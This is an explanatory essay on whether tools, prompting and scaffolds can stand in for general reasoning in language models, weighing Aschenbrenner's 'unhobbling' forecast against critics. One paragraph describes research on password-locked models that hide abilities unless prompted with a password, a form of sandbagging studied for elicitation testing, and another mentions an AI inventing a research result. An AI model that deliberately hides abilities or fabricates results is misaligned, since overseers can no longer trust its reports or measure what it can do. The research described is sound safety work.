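# Can tools and internet access substitute for general reasoning in AI models?

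## What prompting, tools and scaffolds change in a model

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue text one piece at a time. People can change what a model achieves without altering the model itself. They can word the request differently (prompting), connect outside software such as a calculator or a search engine (tools), or run the model inside a program that calls it repeatedly and stores its notes (a scaffold). AI forecasters disagree about how much these additions can achieve, and in particular about whether they can substitute for general reasoning.

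In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 (released in August 2025) on 500 multiplications of numbers with up to 15 significant digits, and forbade it to use a calculator. On the lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 wrote about 21 tokens per problem (a token is a word, part of a word or a few digits) and got 14.2% of the answers exactly right. On the highest setting, it wrote about 8,700 and got 97.8% right. The researchers could not see what ran on OpenAI's side, so they treat these scores as upper bounds.

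When models get a multiplication wrong, their answers tend to be close. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested small models that had to answer at once. Qwen3.5-2B, with about two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), got only 26.5% of products right when both numbers had three digits. Yet across the whole test, its wrong answers were off by just 1.1% on average. Long addition goes wrong in a similar way. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that leading models of 2025 did badly as the numbers grew longer, mostly because they misaligned the numbers or made a mistake on a borderline carry. The carrying errors fit a simple formula in which a sum with n borderline carries comes out right with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability of getting each carry wrong. If p were 2%, about a third of sums with 20 such carries would be wrong. For multiplication,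 *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) attributes the errors to standard training, which does not push a model to learn how digits far apart in the text depend on each other.

A model that makes mistakes in multiplication can get the products right when it is connected to a calculator. Its parameters are the same as before, and it would make the same mistakes without the calculator. The improvement is in the larger system that contains the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes models from systems in this sense. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Although the distinction may not matter to a user who wants numbers multiplied, it matters to a forecaster who wants to predict performance on problems for which nobody has built a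 tool.

Kreitner and colleagues point out that a calculator guarantees the arithmetic, but the model still has to identify each operation and construct it correctly. Suppose a depot ships 4,817 crates in 12 lorries at 3,962 crowns a crate, and someone asks for the total charge. The model has to pick out the number of crates and the price per crate, ignore the number of lorries, choose multiplication and copy the digits without error. If it enters the wrong numbers, the calculator will multiply them correctly, but the total will still be wrong.

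Kreitner and colleagues also trained a tiny model, with 117 million parameters, that takes in each number as a single token built from its binary form. It too got 97.8% of its multiplications right, on the larger set that GPT-5's 500 problems came from. The matching score doesn't mean that the tiny model reasons as well as GPT-5. Models can reach much the same score through long written working, a calculator or a better way of encoding numbers, and the score alone doesn't show which of these produced it.

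### How developers make a model

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, they expose it to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and adjust its parameters so that it predicts this material better. The result, called a base model, contains a great deal of information, but, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, it treats an instruction as text to continue. If a user asks for a recipe, it might well produce a list of further requests for recipes.

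Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of instructions with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, the answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. For mathematics and code, it can come from a program that checks whether the answer is correct. Developers have used reinforcement learning to get models to write a long chain of thought, which is text that works through a problem step by step before the answer. Most of the 8,700 tokens GPT-5 used per multiplication were chain of thought. A prompt that asks for intermediate steps can also get a model to write a chain of thought, without further training.

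Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an idea of how training is divided between stages, because its developers published the data and code for each one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version with 32 billion parameters took about 47 days of base training on up to 1,024 processors, followed by about nine days of post-training. The fine-tuning data for the variant meant for chat and tool use included 227,579 examples of tool use, roughly a tenth of the total. About 29,000 of these recorded an agent using real search software. In the other 200,000 or so, a language model made up the whole exchange, including the user's request and the tool's replies. OpenAI models generated both kinds of example, so Olmo 3 learned to use tools largely by imitating those models.

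The boundary between the two stages is not sharp. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and written-out reasoning into a late part of base training to prepare the model for the next stage.

The phrase "the same model with tools" is therefore ambiguous. Connecting a calculator doesn't change a model's parameters, but training the model on 200,000 tool calls does, and may well teach it other skills too, such as how to break a request into parts. When a model is reported to have improved with tools, the improvement can come from the tools, the training, or both.

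### A tool call, step by step

A tool call is text from the model that makes outside software run and return a result. In the depot example, the application first adds a description of the calculator to the prompt, giving its name, what it does and what inputs it takes. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, explains that these descriptions go into the prompt in a format the company's models were trained on, and that they take up space there like any other text. The model then processes the description together with the question and, instead of answering, writes a short structured request containing the name "multiply" and the numbers 4817 and 3962.

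The model stops after writing the request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own. The application reads the request, does the multiplication and gets 19,084,954. It then sends the model the tool description, the original question and the model's request, with the result added as new text at the end. The model continues from there and may state the total charge or write another call.

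Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, put this formally. A tool is a set of four things, t = {n, d, p, e}: a name, documentation, parameters (here meaning the inputs the tool accepts) and the executable function. Given a query q and k tools, the model M draws its text s from the distribution

P_M(s | q, (n₁, d₁, p₁), …, (n_k, d_k, p_k)).

The model has only a description of the function e, not e itself. When s contains a call c, the system computes r = e(arguments), and the model then draws its next stretch of text from a distribution that also depends on c and r. The tool therefore contributes only through r, which the model still has to use correctly.

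How much a tool helps a model therefore also depends on how the tool is described and whether the model has been trained to use it. Hallinan and colleagues built tests in which tools had missing or very thin descriptions, so a model could learn what they did only by trying them. A method that rewrote the descriptions after observing what happened beat the baselines by 18.6% on average, without changing the tools. For a few common tools, such as one that edits files, Anthropic has trained its Claude models on thousands of successful runs with one exact format. Anthropic says Claude calls these tools more reliably, and recovers from errors better, than it does with a custom tool that does the same job.

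A scaffold is a program that calls a model repeatedly so that it can do a longer piece of work. The simplest scaffold is a loop of a few lines of code. It sends the conversation to the model, runs any tool the model calls, appends the result, and repeats until a reply contains no tool call. Larger scaffolds add things like a web browser or a file where the model can keep notes that would not fit in the prompt. A model that takes many steps toward a goal by itself in a scaffold is called an agent. The scaffold keeps the model running and stores its results, but the model chooses the next step on each pass from the text it is given, unless a programmer has written a plan into the scaffold.

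### What "general reasoning" means

"General reasoning" has no settled definition. Egg Syntax (2024) uses the term to mean both the ability to think carefully and precisely, step by step, and the ability to apply that sort of thinking in novel situations. This definition comes from *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay on whether language models have this ability and whether tools could make up for a lack of it. Some writers say "planning" and mean mostly the careful steps, while François Chollet, one of the people behind a prize for solving the ARC visual puzzles, says "intelligence" and means mostly the novelty. Egg Syntax admits that the definition is incomplete and open to dispute, and treats generality as a matter of degree.

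Long multiplication tests whether a model can follow steps carefully. It barely tests whether the model can handle novelty, because the method is taught in school even if the particular numbers have never appeared together before. A calculator carries out a known procedure for the model but doesn't help it find a procedure for an unfamiliar problem. A code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes, can carry out procedures that nobody built in, but the model has to come up with them.

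Needing a tool should not in itself count against a model, because people need tools too. Egg Syntax gives the example of tic-tac-toe in seven dimensions. The rules take a minute to explain, but a board three cells wide has 2,187 cells and 37,969 winning lines, and hardly anyone could play on it in their head. Egg Syntax concludes that a fair standard would expect a machine to make the kinds of generalisation that come naturally to people, but would not penalise it for failing at the kinds that people also fail at.

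### Three claims about tools

Arguments about tools often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that tools raise scores. One can test this by running the same model on the same questions with and without tools. Ettinger and colleagues set up this comparison for Olmo 3 on short factual questions and on 75 questions about research papers, with the model either able to search or limited to what its parameters contained. Such a test should also measure how much the model writes. GPT-5 gained more than 80 percentage points on multiplication by writing more, with no tools permitted, so if a model writes more when it has tools, part of the gain may come from the extra writing.

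A stronger claim is that tools let a weaker model match a stronger one. Testing this requires running both models with and without the tool, to see whether the gap between them closes, stays the same or widens when both have it. Comparing a small model that has a calculator with a large model that has none may help someone choose which model to pay for, but it doesn't show how they would compare if both had one. Results for Olmo 3 suggest that models with the same tools can still perform differently. On the questions about research papers, the 7-billion-parameter model got 38.2% right and a later 32-billion-parameter release got 55.6%, with the same search tools. In the Qwen 2.5 family, though, the smaller model was slightly ahead, by 29.8% to 26.2%, a difference of fewer than three answers on 75 questions.

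The claim that tools make general reasoning unnecessary goes much further than Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that tools and similar changes will release abilities models already have, since reasoning could be one of those abilities. Higher scores on familiar tasks do little to support the claim. Evidence for it would be a model that reasons poorly about unfamiliar problems without tools but solves such problems with them. Even then, one would have to check where the reasoning took place. If the tool is another language model or a program that plans the sequence of actions, the system still relies on reasoning done outside the model. Evidence against the claim would be gains from tools that shrink as problems become less familiar, or that go mainly to models that already reason well. The best test problems would be new to the model and solvable with its tools, with no ready-made recipe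 for them in the tools or the scaffold.

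## The view that models are held back by how they are used

Some forecasters think that the way people normally use language models hides some of the models' abilities, which are called latent capabilities. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's superalignment team, made the best-known case for this view in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (June 2024), the opening essay of his series *Situational Awareness*. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He expected part of this progress to come from larger and better-trained models, and the rest from "unhobbling", his term for changes that release latent capabilities, such as step-by-step prompting, tools and scaffolds.

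### Three sources of progress

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He starts with compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Citing estimates from the research group Epoch AI, he says OpenAI used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute for GPT-4 (2023) as for GPT-2 (2019), an increase of 3.5 to 4 orders. He then adds algorithmic efficiencies, which let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. He counts a method that needs only a tenth of the compute as one more order of "effective compute". He estimates that such methods added one or two orders between GPT-2 and GPT-4, for a total of 4.5 to 6. He expects another 3 to 6 orders in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of 5, or a factor of 100,000.

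This sum excludes the third source, unhobbling. Compute and better algorithms improve the base model, while unhobbling lets people use more of that model's ability. Aschenbrenner calls it the hardest of the three to quantify and leaves it off his graph of past and future growth, though he guesses that its gains are roughly similar in size to the others.

### The case for hidden ability

Aschenbrenner argues that until chain-of-thought prompting spread, people were making models answer maths problems instantly. He compares this to making a person answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Most people would get it wrong, including many who could solve it on paper. GPT-5 scored far higher on multiplication when it wrote out its working, which fits his account.

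He also expects more hidden ability because of how models learn. On the day the essays came out, he told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner* that learning to predict text gives a model rich internal representations of the world, not just statistics about words. A base model uses these representations only to continue the text it is given. On this account, if a change that uses a small fraction of the compute of pre-training makes the model much better at mathematics, the model probably had the ability already and did not learn it from the change.

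He lists six kinds of unhobbling that developers had already tried.

| Change | Evidence in the essay |
| --- | --- |
| Human-feedback training (reinforcement learning toward answers that people prefer) | Raters liked a small model with this training as much as a model over 100 times larger without it |
| Chain of thought | Worth more than 10 times the effective compute on maths and reasoning problems |
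| Scaffolding | On HumanEval, a set of coding problems, GPT-3.5 with a simple scaffold beat GPT-4 without one. On SWE-bench, a set of real software tasks, GPT-4 went from about 2% to 14–23% with the scaffold of Devin, a coding agent |
| Tools | No figure |
| Context length (how much text a model can take in at once) | Grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to over a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro |
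| Further post-training | GPT-4 rose from about 50% to 72% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from about 40% to 50% on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions |

These figures can't be combined into one number because they measure different things. The hundredfold figure for human-feedback training reflects which answers people prefer. Raters will prefer a small model that answers the question to a large base model that only continues the text, even if the small one has learned less. GPT-4's later gains are also hard to interpret, because the score would look the same whether the extra training let GPT-4 use mathematics it had already learned, as Aschenbrenner believes, or taught it more.

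In the context-length example, Gemini 1.5 Pro was given a grammar and a dictionary of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. It could then translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. The books supplied the knowledge of Kalamang, but Gemini had to be able to learn from them, and that ability would not have been visible without a long context.

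Aschenbrenner compares models without tools to people without calculators and computers, who would also manage much less. He also cites a survey by Epoch AI in which tools, scaffolds and similar techniques often improved performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. But most of the direct evidence he lists is about written reasoning and extra training, so it leaves unclear how much a search engine or a code interpreter adds.

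### From chatbot to coworker

In 2024 models had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer and worked mostly in short exchanges. Aschenbrenner proposes three changes that would turn these chatbots into agents that work like colleagues.

One is onboarding. He compares GPT-4 to a smart new employee who arrived five minutes ago and has read none of the company's documents or messages. A model with a long enough context window could read them all before starting work.

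Aschenbrenner also points to long thinking. He estimates that GPT-4 could keep a chain of thought coherent for some hundreds of tokens. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, that equals a few minutes of work, while a few million tokens would equal months. Few people, however clever, could write a large piece of software in five minutes, and he thinks the same limit explains much of what models could not do.

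The last change is to let a model use a computer as a person does, so that it can join video calls, read shared files, send messages and run a programmer's software. He considers this the most straightforward of the three changes. It is also the part of his forecast where tools matter most. He adds that a model would need to think for long stretches to make full use of a computer on a long project.

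With these changes and five more orders of magnitude of effective compute, he expects something like a "drop-in remote worker" by the end of 2027. It would join a company, learn how things work there, and work on its own for weeks to finish a project. He thinks such systems could automate basically all remote jobs. He also told Patel that he expected models to be smarter than most college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and as smart as the best experts by 2027 or 2028.

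Aschenbrenner says that even with the right tools, a remote worker would probably require "somewhat better base models" than GPT-4, although possibly not much better ones. He also allows that unhobbling may not go as far as he expects, in which case people would have expert chatbots but not expert coworkers.

### Four orders of thinking for three of training

Long thinking is the only one of the three changes for which he estimates an equivalent in training compute. Going from hundreds of tokens to millions is an increase of four orders of magnitude, which he converts into training compute using a conversion rate from a board game.

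Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own two sides. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the program explores a tree of possible continuations, and a larger tree takes more compute. On a nine-by-nine board, Jones let networks at different stages of training search trees of 1 to 512 nodes, where a node is roughly one position considered. A network trained ten times as much could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search.

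Fifteen is about 10^1.2, so 1.2 orders of search were worth one order of training. At that rate, four orders of extra thinking would be worth

4 / 1.2 ≈ 3.3 orders of training.

In the essay, Aschenbrenner rounds this to 3, which he describes as very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In the interview, he said about 3.5. He presents the estimate as conditional on language models behaving like the Hex programs, which requires several things to be true.

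The calculation assumes that the exchange between training and inference compute continues at the same rate over four orders of magnitude, a much wider range than the one in which the rate was measured. Jones's largest search was 512 times the smallest, a range of 2.7 orders, and each network's gains followed an S-curve that flattened at the top. Epoch AI repeated and extended the Hex experiments in *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), and found that the exchange covered at most about 1.6 orders on either side and disappeared as the programs approached perfect play.

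The extra thinking also has to be productive. In Hex, programmers wrote the search procedure, the rules settle who has won, and Jones trained the networks with the same kind of search that they later used. A language model has to decide what to try next, notice its own mistakes and recognise when it has finished. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the models of 2024 got stuck after a while. He thought they might need only a few extra skills, such as planning or correcting errors, and told Patel that developers would need between six months and three years to get this working. In a note to the essay he adds that it will take "a new kind of training", because the internet contains very little text in which someone records every thought over a month's work. The most valuable item in his forecast is therefore something that developers have to train into a model.

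The benefit of extra compute at the time of use also depends on how easily answers can be checked. Epoch AI expected that five or six extra orders of magnitude could save three or four orders of magnitude of training compute, but only on tasks where answers are easy to check and failed attempts do little harm. Writing a program that must pass automatic tests is an example, because a model can produce thousands of attempts and keep one that works. For most language tasks, Epoch AI expected one or two extra orders of magnitude to save about one, and thought that even a combination of techniques would save no more than two or three. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a similar rate, but takes it from Jones and Epoch AI, so it is not independent evidence.

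Finally, the problem has to be within the model's reach. Snell, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), using a Google model on competition mathematics. They let the model revise its answers or search among possible solution steps, and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered without extra compute. The extra compute could put the smaller model ahead on problems it sometimes solved unaided. On the hardest problems, extra compute helped very little, and more pre-training was a better use of it. They also had to fine-tune the smaller model to revise and check its work because prompting alone was not enough, which agrees with Aschenbrenner's note about training.

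Later evidence suggests that the rate carries over to language models better than the range does. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared many models on the hardest part of GPQA. To score 70%, one group of models used 1.6 million tokens, while models with ten times as much training compute used 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but those token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is almost exactly the Hex rate. The agreement may be partly luck, because the two groups differed in more than training compute, and tokens from a large model usually take more compute than tokens from a small one.

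In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, although on several tests newer models could use more tokens before this happened. The gain per extra token also varied with the task. Of two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, while the smaller gained more on tau2-bench, an easier test. By contrast, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, report that the best performance of eight open models kept rising with compute, but that reaching it required choosing the right method for each model and problem difficulty. None of these results shows four orders of magnitude more thinking replacing three orders of magnitude more training on open-ended work of the kind a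 remote employee does.

### Whether the view can be tested

Critics object that no evidence could count against the idea of hobbling, because its supporters treat GPT-4's successes as evidence of ability and its failures as evidence that something is holding it back. Aschenbrenner is open to this objection because he compares GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler and then attributes most of its limitations to hobbling. The comparison seems to describe an improved GPT-4 that nobody has seen. Failed attempts to bring out an ability don't settle whether the model has it, because there is always another prompt or scaffold to try.

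The objection is a good one against anyone who mentions hobbling only after a model has failed. It has less force against a forecaster who says beforehand which change is missing, what it will achieve and by when, as Aschenbrenner does with his three changes and his date of 2027. But even if a change works, we still have to find out whether it released an ability the model already had or taught it a new one.

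Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, accept that a latent ability and an absent one can look the same from behaviour alone. They propose measuring how much information training has to add. The model sees n training examples one by one. Before it learns from each example, the researchers record how many bits it would take to specify the correct answer, given the model's prediction. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a surprise costs a lot. They add up these costs and subtract what the finished model would need for n new examples:

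EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ under the parameters θᵢ₋₁ that the model has just before it learns from that example, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples. EDL stands for excess description length.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each pure guess adds one bit to a model's EDL. One model guesses on the first 10 and then gets everything right with full confidence, so its EDL is 10 bits. Another has to guess on 600 before it gets everything right, so its EDL is 600 bits. Both models' accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, but the first needed little more than a hint about which of its abilities to use. EDL depends on the training method, so a fair comparison has to keep that method fixed. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure with simplified examples, and applying it to an ability as broad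 as planning would be much harder.

For some tasks, experiments on real models also support this view. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Models have millions or billions of parameters, and such a small fraction of them has little room to store a new skill.

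Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared base models with versions trained to write long chains of thought. For each pair, they identified between 5 and 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or going back to try something else, and found a way to push the base model's internal activity toward each kind. They then had the base model write the answers, and used the trained version only to decide when to push and toward which step. For four models trained with reinforcement learning, this closed about 76% of the gap in maths scores between the base and trained versions, with a push on only about 5–12% of tokens. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to have taught these models when to use steps that the base model could already take.

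That is good evidence for Aschenbrenner's view, but the same method closed only 11% of the gap for four other models, which had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning. Imitation seems to have given them something that their base models lacked. The tests were also all mathematics problems with definite answers, which are very different from a project that takes weeks.

The complaint that one can always try another prompt also has a partial answer. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring the abilities out without it. A few good demonstrations were often enough. If the same method fails on an ordinary model, the ability is probably missing. This inference is weaker when nobody can write good demonstrations, for instance because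 the ability exceeds that of human experts. Aschenbrenner's forecast includes such abilities.

Each part of the view could be refuted. An ability is not latent if a model still fails when given good demonstrations, room for long working and the right tools, and succeeds only after developers add about as much information as it would take to teach the ability from scratch. The four-for-three estimate is wrong if, on tasks whose answers are hard to check, performance levels off after one or two orders of magnitude more thinking. The forecast fails if, at the end of 2027, models can absorb a company's files, work coherently through millions of tokens and operate a computer freely, but still cannot do a remote worker's job. It also fails if developers have not managed those three changes by then, because Aschenbrenner predicted that the unhobbling would be finished in time, though a defender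 could still say that the ability is there and the unhobbling is incomplete.

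## The view that using tools well already takes general reasoning

Critics of Aschenbrenner doubt that a search engine or a code interpreter can do much for a model that cannot tell when it needs one. Kannegieter (2024) argues in *AI Timelines and National Security* that internet access does not make a model any better at deciding what to look up, when to do it, which results to believe or how to avoid making things up. He says these decisions require general intelligence. If he is right, connecting a model to tools cannot give it general intelligence, because it needs some to use them well. He raises the same objection to chain of thought, which helps only if the model breaks a problem into the right smaller questions and answers each correctly.

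Other critics argue more specifically that models are bad at recognising what they don't know. A small child knows very little but can notice a gap and try to fill it. A model that cannot tell its knowledge from its guesses has no basis for planning what to learn or look up next. On this view, better prompts and scaffolds improve a model's performance slightly but don't fix this weakness.

Kannegieter mentions lawyers who unknowingly filed briefs that cited invented court cases. A legal database could have shown in seconds that the cases didn't exist. But access to the database gives a model no reason to look up a case it treats as real.

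### Is the limit real, and can anything remove it?

The objection matters most if models lack general reasoning, and in mid-2024 there was a serious case that they did. In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, Egg Syntax divided the dispute into three successive questions: whether the limit is real or only apparent, whether larger models will overcome it if it is real, and whether tools and scaffolds can make up for it if larger models won't. Aschenbrenner's forecast is in serious trouble only if the limit is real and neither scale nor tools can overcome it, in which case the field needs at least one more breakthrough. If larger models learn to reason in general, it hardly matters to the forecast whether tools could have made up for the limit.

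The best-known argument that the limit is real comes from François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. In June 2024 Chollet told Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that people were confusing skill with intelligence. He thinks a language model stores many small solution programs and, when given a familiar kind of problem, fetches the right one and fills in the new values, which looks like reasoning. He therefore regards GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that leading models almost always got right, as a test of memory.

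Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to build a new program on the spot when no stored one fits, and to learn an unfamiliar skill from very little data. More training gives a model more skills without making it more intelligent. Training also can't cover every task, because the possible tasks are endless and the world keeps changing. Many insects survive on behaviour fixed in their genes, and Chollet thinks people would too if their surroundings were predictable enough.

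Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist whose group tests language models on planning, argues that they cannot plan unaided. One of the group's tests is blocks world, in which the model must find the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. The group also disguised the problems by changing the words, so that one object might "feast" another. This would not affect a conventional planning program, which doesn't use the meanings of the words. The language models of the time could solve some of the ordinary problems but almost none of the disguised ones, which suggests that they had been relying on similar examples in their training text. Egg Syntax took this as strong evidence, but cautioned that the disguise worked against what language models have learned best, which is how English is used. Some versions replaced the words with random strings of letters, which would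 confuse most people too.

Kannegieter offered similar evidence. Models that had learned "A is B" often could not work out that B is A, and GPT-4 never scored above 10% on arithmetic with numbers of five or more digits. The arithmetic example is now out of date, because GPT-5 can multiply long numbers.

Egg Syntax found mixed evidence on whether scale would help. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two AI researchers, had suggested that models can already reason and are merely unreliable. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 15-step task only 46% of the time (0.95^15 ≈ 0.46), but at 99% per step it will succeed 86% of the time. A modest improvement in accuracy per step could therefore look like a sudden new ability to plan.

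Egg Syntax thought that tools might well fill the gap. A model could pass a planning problem to a classical planner such as STRIPS, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a stated goal. But scaffolds like AutoGPT had disappointed people in 2023, most plausibly because the models in them were poor at planning and at handling anything new. Egg Syntax also worried about speed, because every tool call makes the model stop and wait. He compared this to a computer that runs out of working memory and has to keep fetching data from its disk, which slows it almost to a halt. A model that had to reason through tools at every step might be too slow to be useful, except on problems such as new research where a long wait is worth it.

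### The argument step by step

Put together, these objections amount to an argument with three premises.

1. Using a tool well means noticing a need for it, choosing the right one, framing the request, judging the result and knowing when to stop.
2. Each of these takes general reasoning.
3. The tool does none of them for the model.

If using tools well already takes general reasoning, a tool cannot substitute for it. The further conclusion that tools will do little for actual models depends on a separate claim, that those models lack general reasoning. A new model could make that claim false without affecting the rest of the argument.

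The list of five tasks fits an agent that decides for itself what to do, but it fits less well when a developer has made some of the decisions in advance. To catch invented court cases, for example, a law firm could have a program look up every citation in every brief. Nobody then has to notice a need or choose a tool, the request is just the name of the case, and the work stops when the list runs out. The program would catch every case that does not exist. It would miss a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's point, because that requires reading the case and following the argument.

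Whether using tools takes general reasoning depends on how familiar the situation is. In Chollet's terms, a model that sees two long numbers and calls a calculator may only be fetching a stored routine. But if a company gives a model access to 200 internal databases and asks why its sales fell in March, the model has to think of possible causes, guess which databases would show them, and decide whether a dip in one table is the explanation or a recording error. No stored routine covers all of that. Noticing that a tool is needed can be the hardest part, because there is often no obvious sign that knowledge is missing. A model reading an old contract may not look up an ordinary word whose meaning has changed since the contract was written.

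This makes the second premise too broad, but the critics can limit it to unfamiliar work and keep most of their argument, because Aschenbrenner's remote worker would constantly face unfamiliar problems.

The claim that tools do none of the judging is the weakest of the three. It is true of a calculator, which will multiply whatever numbers it is given, even the wrong ones. But when a program fails to run, a code interpreter returns an error message that often identifies the faulty line. That helps the model judge its own work, and a set of automatic tests can signal when to stop. A planner does the planning itself, which many people would count as part of general reasoning. The model still has to describe the problem correctly, including the goal and the allowed actions. If the model leaves out a constraint, the planner will return a valid plan for a different problem.

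### Handing the decision to another tool

If deciding when to call a tool is the hard part, a developer could give that decision to a router, a program that reads each request and picks a tool. Something would still have to decide when to consult the router and whether to trust its choice. If a third program did that, the same question would arise about it, and so on without end.

In practice, developers stop the regress quite easily. They can run the router on every request, so that no separate step is needed to decide whether to consult it. This fixed rule removes the need for reasoning at that point, provided that whoever wrote it foresaw the situation. Developers can also use a second language model as the router, or ask a person to approve each choice. The system as a whole then still reasons, but the reasoning has only moved to another part of it.

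*Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* divides agency into goals, the capacity to act, an understanding of the situation and the capacity to plan. Someone making tea, for example, wants a cup of tea, has hands, knows where the kettle is and plans the steps. These can be separate components of a system, and a component need not be an agent itself. So the model that writes the tool calls doesn't have to be the part that plans, although some part must plan if the task is new. This makes it hard to argue from a single model's weaknesses to the limits of every system that contains it.

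A fixed rule can also cover more than one might expect. ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the ARC series, consists of small games with no instructions or stated goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold called Schema that makes a model write its theory of the game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. When a prediction fails, the model revises the theory. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 95% on the public games with Schema and 13% without it, using the same parameters both times.

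Schema's designers supplied a general routine for checking ideas against observations, so they did not have to foresee each move. The routine took over much of the judging, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing outside a model can improve its judgement. Critics can fairly reply that the model still had to identify the objects on the screen and think up the theories, and that a model unable to do so would have had nothing to test. They can add that some of the reasoning was human, because people wrote the routine.

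### Models that cannot judge and models that judge badly

The counter-argument has a strong and a weak version, which lead to different forecasts. The strong version is that language models cannot judge when and how to use tools, except by repeating patterns from training. If so, tools will fail whenever a situation is new, no matter how much the tools improve. The weak version is that models can make these judgments, but not as well as the work requires. If this is right, tools will help somewhat now and more as models improve.

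A reasonable number of successes on new problems is enough to refute the strong version. Chollet set himself a similar test in 2024, when he told Patel he would change his mind about language models if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which they adapted to something truly new. The evidence since then has gone against the strong version. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in September 2026 on games outside the public set, with a standard scaffold that lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. To choose useful notes in an unexplained game, a model has to judge how to use a tool in a new situation, and a model that could only repeat old patterns should do this badly.

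The weak version is harder to dismiss. How good a model's judgement has to be depends on how much harm an error would do, and Kannegieter points out that nobody would ride in a self-driving car that was right 90% of the time. He also worries about errors that build on each other, as when an AI doing research makes up a result and designs its next experiments around it. A job with ten tool calls, each involving the five decisions in the first premise, contains 50 decisions. If a model gets each one right 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it will finish only about 8% of such jobs. At 99% it will finish about 61%. Real agents sometimes recover, so these figures are too low, but they show how a model can make sensible decisions nearly all the time and still be unreliable at long jobs. How often models call tools at the right moment has to be measured.

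The most common reply to both versions is that people judge imperfectly too. In the discussion under *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), Egg Syntax's follow-up essay, one reader brings up the Wason selection task. In its usual form, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The right answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule, but most people pick E alone or E and 4. The task is a small test of deciding what to look up, which critics say models cannot do. The same reader adds that psychologists had looked for trick questions and seldom paid people enough to think hard, and that critics often test models on trick questions too.

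The reader goes on to suggest that people manage by recognising, somewhat better than chance, when they have got something right, and then building on it. A little arithmetic shows how much this can achieve. Suppose that 30% of a model's searches turn up something useful. The model keeps 80% of the useful results, but it also keeps 20% of the useless ones, and it searches again whenever it rejects a result. The chance that a result it keeps is useful is

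(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%.

Fairly crude judgement has doubled the success rate. If the model kept useful and useless results equally often, searching again would leave the rate at 30%. But the calculation assumes that each search is independent. A model that has misunderstood the question may keep accepting the same kind of wrong answer when it searches again.

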